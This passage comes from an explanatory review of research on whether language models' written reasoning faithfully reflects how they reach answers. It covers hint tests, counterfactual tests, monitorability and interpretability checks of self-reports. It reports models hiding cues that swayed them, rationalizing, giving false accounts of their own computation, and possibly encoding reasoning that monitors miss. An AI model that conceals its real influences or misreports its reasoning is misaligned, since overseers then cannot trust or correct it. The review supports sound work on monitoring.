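- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The version it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

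GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49% of 4,834. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Hint tests give much higher rates of unfaithful reasoning than paired questions do, partly because the two rates are calculated differently. The hint-test rate counts only the cases in which the cue changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair they asked about. If all cases are counted, Young's figure of 30% unacknowledged cues falls to about 10%, because most of his cues did not change the answer. The remaining difference may be real, but paired questions can also miss unfaithful reasoning, since they detect only one kind of hidden influence, a lean towards yes or no, and only when it is strong enough to produce repeated contradictions.

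A model's answers to paired questions may also have an innocent explanation. Different wording may lead it to recall different facts, and its stated reasoning from those facts may be the real basis for its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the models' internal activations partly encoded the lean toward one answer before any reasoning began. They also saw models change a film's release date between two versions of a question, and each date supported the same answer. This evidence favours rationalization but does not prove it for any particular pair.

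### Changing the factor that the text names

Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether the reason it gives influenced the answer. For the applicant whose lender blamed her income, they would run her application again with only the income changed. This reverses the hint test, which starts with a known influence and looks for it in the explanation.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, give a formal version of this test. The tester identifies the factor that the model's reasoning presents as decisive and writes a new prompt in which that factor is different. The model scores 0 if its reasoning accounts for the difference between the two cases and −1 if it does not. They propose using such scores to train models as well as to test them, but their position paper reports no results for this test.

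The converse test has an advantage over the hint test, because the tester does not have to guess in advance what might influence the model. But it can wrongly fail an explanation when two factors are each enough to produce the answer. If the applicant's income is too low and her postcode is also on list B, raising her income will not change the refusal, even though low income may have been a genuine reason for it. The test also passes an explanation that names one real influence but omits three others.

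Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, broaden the idea by testing whether the reasoning helps a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. The reader, another language model, is given the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer to the changed question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning. The reasoning helped if the reader is right only with it, and misled the reader if the reader is right only without it.

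They changed the questions in two ways. Some changes removed a cue, such as the professor's opinion. Others were more general, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, or replacing "most" with "least". For the general changes, they chose questions on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer, so that the reader could not succeed just by answering the question.

For cues, they scored the reader with

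G = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the reader identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that the reader correctly clears. If a model attributed every answer to the professor, the reader would have 100% recall and 0% specificity, for a score of 0. The same model would score 100% on the ordinary hint test, which includes only the answers that the cue changed.

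Hase and Potts then trained models to write reasoning that scored well. When the reasoning misled the reader, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence, and training favoured the new version. The score for cues rose by about 35 points. The training did not penalise models for following cues, so a trained model might defer to the professor as often as before but disclose it. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, got a similar result in three smaller models by adjusting the models' internal numbers as they ran. The models used cues about as often as before but mentioned more of them.

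For the general changes, the reader's accuracy rose by only 2 points. There was room for a larger gain, since typically about a quarter of the texts led to a wrong prediction before training. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for it. Hase and Potts may therefore have taught the models to report one kind of influence, but taught them much less about how to describe their reasoning in general.

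## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A hint test checks whether a model's reasoning text mentions something that influenced the answer, but not whether the text itself influenced it. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but the answer may already be determined before the model starts writing. To find out, researchers keep the question the same, change the reasoning text, and see whether the answer changes.

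Written reasoning can correctly describe how an answer was reached even if it didn't affect the answer. MYCIN's printed explanations never affected a diagnosis, but they were mostly faithful because the program translated them from a record of its steps. A language model has no such readable record, so if its written reasoning didn't affect the answer, there is little reason to expect it to describe how the model reached that answer.

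### Four ways to change the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues devised four tests and ran them on a model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning texts for each question. The texts averaged four sentences.

One question concerns an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty percent of them own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, got 7.2%, and chose option D.

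One test cuts the model's written reasoning short and makes it answer immediately. For example, if the model still chose D after writing only that 30% of Huhulians own a TV, it did not need to write out the multiplication to reach that answer.

Another test has a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning so that it is wrong, and the first model continues from there. In the Huhulian example, the altered sentence said that 20% of the owners had at least four TVs. The first model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose C, 4.67%, although D was slightly closer to 6%. If its answer had not depended on the written reasoning, it would have stayed with D.

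An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or detected the mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models sometimes correct a written mistake without writing the correction. Lanham and colleagues also judged only that at least 80% of the inserted sentences were plausible mistakes, so some may not have been proper mistakes.

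The paraphrasing test is meant to detect information hidden in the wording of the written reasoning. Another model rewords the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. If the original model had stored something useful in its choice of words or punctuation, its accuracy should fall.

The filler test replaces all of the model's written reasoning with rows of dots. A longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, regardless of the text's content. If dots helped as much as sentences, the model could be doing useful reasoning that the text doesn't show.

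### What the tests found in 2023

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and dots did not improve it. For this model, the benefit of writing seemed to come from the meaning of the sentences. That may not hold for every model. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately.

Cutting the text or inserting mistakes had very different effects on different tasks. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

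| Task | Text cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
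| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets, where it was probably unnecessary in most cases.

The reasoning could also change answers without improving them. It had its second-largest effect on answers to the logic questions, where accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and it made the model worse at completing texts. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge whether a model is using its written reasoning.

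Lanham and colleagues cautioned that each of these tests can rule out a particular way for the text to be unfaithful, but cannot confirm that the text is faithful. Confirming that would require an independent view of the model's process, which the researchers did not have.

### The effect of model size

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by counting how often each model's answer with written reasoning differed from its answer without it. On seven of the eight tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. Later papers often summarise this result more broadly, as showing that larger models are less faithful.

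On six tasks, however, the 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer more often than the smaller models did, so on most tasks reliance on the written reasoning was greatest at a middle size. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that these models were not yet capable of using it.

In a test with addition problems, which varied in difficulty by how many numbers the model had to add, models relied less on their written reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. This reliance probably depends mainly on how hard a task is for a particular model. A current model can do many of the 2023 tasks easily, so its written reasoning on them may well be less necessary than the table suggests.

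These comparisons measure how much a model relies on its written reasoning, which is only part of faithfulness. A small model whose answers depend on its written reasoning may still leave out a cue that influenced them.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, and on 198 harder questions from GPQA.

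They stopped each reasoning text at many points. At each point, they made the model answer immediately and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer the text had indicated so far. Gemini could reply that the text did not yet indicate one.

On MMLU, the models' forced answers usually matched their final ones from the beginning, but Gemini could not identify the answer from the written reasoning until later. On GPQA, which is harder, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers and Gemini's readings improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA, so some of that model's reasoning was performative even on the harder questions. A third method, which estimated the answer from the models' internal activity, showed the same pattern.

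In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The internal estimate put its confidence in its final answer at over 90% before it wrote anything. It still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Its estimated confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish on 215 of 522 MMLU questions, or about 41%.

Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The model first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its estimated confidence moved to another option at about the point where it wrote that the two versions differ.

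Boppana and colleagues propose a less sinister explanation than the word "theater" suggests. Standard training rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and gives it little reason to be brief or to state a conclusion as soon as it reaches one.

Some of this text may also be real checking. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer might sensibly go through the other options, and her confidence would hardly change if she found nothing wrong. The same pattern in a model would count as performative. But most such checks on MMLU seem to have made little difference. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once its estimated confidence reached 95%, it produced 68% less text and kept 97% of its accuracy.

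Expressions of doubt were more informative. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation about twice as often per step in the less confident texts. These expressions did not reliably coincide with changes in its confidence, so a "wait" suggests that the model had difficulty with a question but doesn't show exactly when its answer changed.

### Which steps change the answer

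Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual reasoning steps on maths problems. They stopped the text before and after each step and had the model continue 50 times from each point. They then counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. The importance of a step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the text so far, a is the next step, V is the share of continuations that reach the original answer before the step, and Q is the share that do so after it.

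In a geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important on the page. The first said that it might have made an error in the setup and would check again, and this did not change the share. The second, which came later, said that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a sign error, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

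Important steps were rare. In the main test, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text. The best model beat chance, but its score was about a ninth of what a perfect judge could have achieved given the measurement noise.

Training models specifically for this task helped, mainly with texts that ended in a wrong answer. The trained models reached roughly half of the achievable score on those texts, compared with 10–20% on texts that ended in a right answer. This may be because an obvious blunder is easier to recognise than the idea that solves a problem. Wrong answers also often appeared suddenly in the last step, which makes that step an easy guess.

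The study used only language models as judges, so it does not measure how well people would do. Levy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human readers also failed to identify the causal relations between parts of a reasoning text.

This measure can miss steps that a model needs. Suppose a model always adds up a long column correctly if it writes down the running totals, but can't without them. Continuing from any point in the text, it would reach the right answer, so every step would score 0. Lanham and colleagues' cutting test would show that the totals matter, because it makes the model answer without writing the rest.

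The measure also adds to what hint tests can show. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 accounts of personal disputes in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. Without the cue, 58% of the reasoning texts had at least one step that clearly affected the answer. Adding the cue reduced that share to 15%, and the model then agreed with the cue 95% of the time. The cue had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even when the reasoning mentions the cue, the cue may not have affected the answer through that reasoning.

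### Text that is necessary but misleading

A test can show that a model needs its written reasoning without showing that the text means what it appears to mean. Levy and colleagues ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. Between resets, the solver can read the board and add one word. The solver would need the board, but might write only results or use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

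A language model is in a similar position. The text contains all the information that one round of computation passes to the next, because the model can recompute any saved internal numbers from it.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

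If the program writes down each number and reads the list back, it needs the 14 to get 42. But the list does not show any multiplication or addition, and a different method could have produced the same list.

A second program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would still report 42. Someone reading the list in the ordinary way would get every number wrong.

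The mistake test cannot distinguish these programs. The first reports 44 if a tester changes its 14 to 15, and so does the second if the tester changes its 24 to 25. Both programs' answers depend on what they have written, but only the first program's numbers mean what a reader would expect. Paraphrasing would not expose the code either if the paraphrase kept the numbers.

The example proves only that such a code is possible. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on large amounts of ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary senses. The Huhulian example is consistent with this, since the model responded to "20%" by calculating 20% of 30%, as a person would.

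Tests that cut or alter a model's written reasoning can identify cases where the model relies on it, but they cannot guarantee that the model wrote down everything relevant, according to *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* nevertheless calls some written reasoning only "lossy, not false", and considers it useful if someone validates it.

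Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete texts as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures.

### Tasks too hard to do silently

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepts that reasoning texts leave things out, but asks whether they contain enough for developers to monitor a model in practice. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad, a tool that a model uses when it has to remember or plan many steps. A reader can learn from how the model uses the scratchpad, even if the text is not meant as a description of the model's reasoning.

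METR tested models on questions they could answer only by using a clue. According to METR's progress report for June–August 2025, when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

If a leaked answer key lists "B", a model can copy the letter without writing anything about the key. If the answer key is encrypted with a cipher that takes ten steps to undo, the model will probably have to write out some of the steps, and a monitor can recognise them.

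Scott Emmons and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emmons's group attributed the failures in earlier tests to tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning, where the text could be a rationalization. When the tasks required written reasoning, monitors caught all or nearly all of what they were meant to detect.

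These results weaken the whiteboard argument in practice. A text could in principle be in code, but ordinary reading worked well on the hard tasks in these experiments. By contrast, a model can answer many of the questions in hint tests without reasoning, and following a hint is even easier.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect a given property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025) popularised the term by calling the monitoring of such text a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They also warned, as Young notes, that training can make the text less informative.

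Melody Guan and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a set of public tests. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can find evidence that the change influenced the model.
- Process tests ask whether the text reveals a valid route to a correct answer, such as the theorem a proof depends on.
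- Outcome-property tests ask whether a monitor can detect a property of the result, such as cheating on a programming task that has no honest solution.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a version in which the monitor is given the reasoning but not the final answer. The intervention and outcome-property scores, like Hase and Potts's, reflect both false alarms and missed cases.

An unfaithful text can still be monitorable. The hint-test text that said "I also arrive at B" was unfaithful, but it mentioned the professor, so a monitor might correctly guess that the professor's opinion had swayed the model.

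Conversely, an account can be faithful without helping the monitor predict anything. A lending model might accurately describe how it weighed income and debt, but in notation the monitor cannot follow. Even a clear account might not help with a particular question, such as whether the model would behave differently if it knew that nobody was checking.

Monitorability depends on the monitor and on the property it is looking for. This makes monitorability easier to test than faithfulness, because a tester can check a prediction about behaviour without knowing how the model works inside. But a high score for one property is weak evidence of a high score for another.

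Developers have begun to report these scores for their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an intervention test with 30 responses to each version of a question. Its team used one set of responses to choose questions on which the change had an effect, and a fresh set to score the monitor. With so few responses, chance makes some effects look larger than they are, and reusing the same set would favour the questions with exaggerated effects. On the process tests, Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

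*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a finding by Guan and colleagues that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. DiffusionGemma wrote less than the Gemma model its developers compared it with, but its overall monitorability was similar. It did not misbehave on the one public outcome-property test, so the monitor had nothing to detect there.

### Influences missing from a necessary text

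Bürger and colleagues tested the claim that written reasoning becomes monitorable once the model needs it. In one task, a model used a patient's medical details and laboratory results to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers deleted one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and had the model diagnose the patient up to 2,000 times with and without it.

They estimated the smallest share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced:

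R = (p<sub>with</sub> − p<sub>without</sub>) / p<sub>with</sub>

The two values of p are the model's rates of correct diagnosis with and without the detail. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% of the time without it. Then R is (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, which means that sex influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. If the reasoning uses sex as a reason in 2% of the correct answers, the monitorability score is 2/20, or 0.1. A score of 1 means the test found no shortfall in how often the reasoning uses the detail.

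To rule out rationalization, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either as a reason, and both scores were close to zero.

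This does not contradict Emmons and colleagues' measurements, because a model can need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. It might have to write down a conversion of the laboratory values, then take the patient's sex into account in a single step as it answers. The text would then show the conversion but not the use of the patient's sex.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry both seem to have acted mostly through the written reasoning, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps that were about something else. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and added the sex only when the model had settled on a diagnosis. Adding it then had about 7% of the usual effect. For the thyroxine entry, the figure was 14%.

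Bürger and colleagues suspect that a model's written reasoning can be monitored when the model must spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. METR's clues probably met this condition, since the model had to work on the clue itself, but a patient's sex did not.

Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, and they tested harmless influences rather than dangerous behaviour. As in the ordinary hint test, a model that claimed every possible influence would get full marks. But the omissions would matter in a setting like the lender's, where an auditor checking whether a model had used an applicant's sex could read detailed reasoning that the model needed to reach its answer and find no sign that it had.

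## Comparing a model's self-report with its internal activity

If an auditor could see how the thyroid model reached its diagnosis, they could check, without relying on its written reasoning, whether it had used the patient's sex. MYCIN's history tree recorded how it reached its conclusions. Apart from its text, a language model provides only numbers that people cannot interpret directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, try to translate those numbers into steps that a person can follow, which they can then compare with the model's own account.

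### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two main pathways working at the same time. One estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other used only the last digits, drawing on a memorised result for 6 + 9 to establish that the sum ended in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

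When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They also traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same pathways as before, so asking the question in ordinary English had not made Claude switch to the school method.

Claude's answer is a good argument that 95 is correct, and it is partly right about the process, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the tracing showed no carrying and no separate addition of the tens.

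Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation of how it adds differs from its actual method because it learned them in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying the 1. Its method of adding developed as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in that process required it to resemble the school method. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly argued that people explain their choices with theories learned from their culture.

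In another of the team's cases, Claude's explanation matched its internal activity. The question described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked for one more symptom to check. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question never mentioned preeclampsia, but the model's internal activity represented it before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed this activity, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

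In a third case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude's output recommended asking about chest pain, with the explanation that the answer would change the approach to diagnosis. The researchers could not tell from the trace whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

The traces in these cases are attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model's internal activity contribute to one word of its output. Their basic units are features, patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 6". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which goes roughly as follows:

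1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the layers that process information at each word. Penalise it for using many features at once, so that each feature is more likely to have a clear meaning. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time.
2. For one prompt, replace those layers with the features. Add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity, and copy the original model's attention weights.
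3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and error nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles.

The contribution from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

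A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> · w<sub>s→t</sub>

where a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the strength of the connection on that prompt. If "ends in 6" has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to the feature for 6 + 9, it contributes 1.5.

An attribution graph is built from a surrogate model that has to imitate the original layer by layer, instead of only matching its answers. The imitation is incomplete, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A smaller model with 18 layers had an error of 11.5%, but when the team left out the error nodes, the features produced the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because the team had excluded words that the original predicted with high confidence.

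The first graphs also did not explain how the model set its attention weights. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking B as the correct option led to the answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap when checking the results of hint tests, because they mostly use multiple-choice questions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention to the graphs.

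The graph also leaves out inactive features, although they can matter. Claude has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and a familiar name can suppress them. If Claude then makes something up, it does so partly because those features are inactive, which the graph does not show.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones. Researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, as well as Anthropic, have since replicated and extended the method. Neuronpedia, a website for such tools, presents their work.

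### Whether the mismatch lies in the tool

If a graph disagrees with the model's account, the graph may be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a second network that reproduced the original network's activity perfectly might use a different mechanism.

People can also mislabel a correct feature. When the researchers worked only from examples of text, they sometimes labeled the 6 + 9 feature as "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this by running the model on every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, but there is no complete list of inputs for a subject like refusing harmful requests.

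The researchers' main reply is to change features inside the original model and observe how its answer changes. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

The researchers also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude in effect added 36 to 1959 to predict the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction became 1998. This result would be hard to explain if the feature's label were merely an accident of how they had traced the first sum.

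The answer 98 does not rule out the school method, because someone who misread 36 as 39 and carried in the usual way would also get 98. Better evidence against the school method is that disturbing the last-digit features left the "near 92" features mostly intact. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so disturbing the ones should have affected it. A better test would swap in last digits that add up to 3. A model that carried would then answer 83, while one that relied on "near 92" would answer 93.

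Tests across many prompts moderately support the graphs. The influence a graph predicted one feature would have on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. But when the researchers made the same change in the surrogate and in the original model, the results were similar one layer later and diverged increasingly after that. They also usually reported interventions at the layer where the effect was largest.

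Interventions are better at confirming that a pathway exists than at ruling out others. The evidence that Claude used an approximate sum is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did not also carry the 1, since carrying could have happened in the activity that the features failed to reproduce.

### Asking a model about a planted concept

In the addition case, the model's report was inaccurate. To find out whether a model can ever report its own state, researchers have to establish separately that the model has information about the state, that the state causes the report, and that the report is accurate. A model that says it is a language model is correct, but it may have learned the sentence in training, in which case its present state has little to do with the report.

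Binder and colleagues (2024) studied whether models could predict their own behaviour. Success suggests that a model has information about its own tendencies. But most studies before 2025 did not look at the model's internal activity, so they could not show whether a particular internal state caused a report.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tried to control a model's internal state directly. He recorded the model's activity when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in its activity, planted the pattern in some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

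Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. If it had already mentioned the concept, it might have inferred the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when he planted the concept at the best layer and strength. When he planted nothing, it reported no planted thoughts in 100 trials.

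To test whether planting a concept simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey planted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. The number of yeses did not rise. Random patterns had to be stronger to make the model report a planted thought, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The result depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model seemed to recognise the planted concept in just 2 of 50 replies.

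In the successful trials, the planted state caused Claude's report, and Claude named the state correctly. This finding does not cover the rest of the reply. Claude described one planted thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey had no way to check this. He warns that Claude may invent such details, so a reply can begin with an accurate report and continue with a false one.

In another experiment, the report depended on an internal state but was false. Lindsey forced Claude to answer "bread" to an unrelated sentence and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally Claude said that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had planted the activity pattern for "bread" in Claude before the forced answer, it was more likely to claim that it had chosen the word, and it made up a reason. Planting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. Claude was therefore using a record of its earlier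 state, which Lindsey had altered. People in the choice-blindness experiment similarly gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had not picked.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the planted-thought test on large open-source models. These models could tell that something had changed even when they could not reliably say what. They often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple", and the wrong guesses tended to come early in the reply. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that these models can detect a disturbance than that they can accurately report its content.

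Claude Opus 4.1 may be better at identifying the content of a planted thought. It did best with abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal", which a habit of guessing "apple" would not explain. But Lindsey noticed that when one version of Claude Opus 4 falsely reported a planted thought, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found that the model detected planted thoughts at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role it had learned after its initial training. Some of the model's internal features respond to the planted pattern and suppress others that promote a default answer of "No". This would explain how a model can report that a thought was planted without identifying the thought, since suppressing the "No" does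 not supply the thought's name.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activity that it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in activity at one layer would affect what the model says. For layer ℓ it uses

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

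Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activity at layer ℓ and word position t, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the activity at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. The averaging picks out activity that tends to lead to a word in many contexts, even if the model is not about to output that word. The lens converts the model's activity at one moment into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activity that a few such words can describe.

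In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, a lens, a tool for reading the model's internal activity, showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers had selected these patterns for their effect on words, so some success was likely. They therefore split a fuller representation of each concept into two parts. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the activity, but swapping it alone succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest succeeded in 5% of trials, and in none when they kept the relevant J-space activity fixed. This is strong evidence for the second claim, that a particular internal state causes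 the report.

The internal state that causes a model's report may not be the one that controls its behaviour. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When asked which language a passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

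A test of line lengths gave a similar result. Claude could continue a text with lines of the right length while no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and Claude answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

In ordinary use the two representations would presumably agree, and the report would be accurate. But these experiments suggest that a model can use information from one representation and report it from another. This may help explain the addition case, where the model added correctly with one method but described another.

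The lens can show some intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order at successive layers. Ericsson and Simon thought people could report results of this kind.

The lens also revealed a conflict that Claude's text left out. The researchers found pairs of options where Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one, then forced it to begin its answer by choosing the other. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the forced choice. Reading "BUT" as an objection is an interpretation, though the word was much weaker when the researchers forced the preferred option or made Claude state a factual error.

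The Jacobian lens is also an approximation. It covers only concepts that the model represents with a single vocabulary item, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model is not using the concept. For example, swapping number words often failed to change the answer. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong patterns for them. The successful swaps are safer evidence because they changed the output of the original model.

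Outside checks are still limited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary was more like peer review than an independent replication.

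### Training models to report their states

Models might report their states more reliably if developers trained them to. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report planted concepts, including ones it had not been trained on. In one example, it correctly reported a thought about a volcano. Training can therefore produce at least one part of introspection in a small model.

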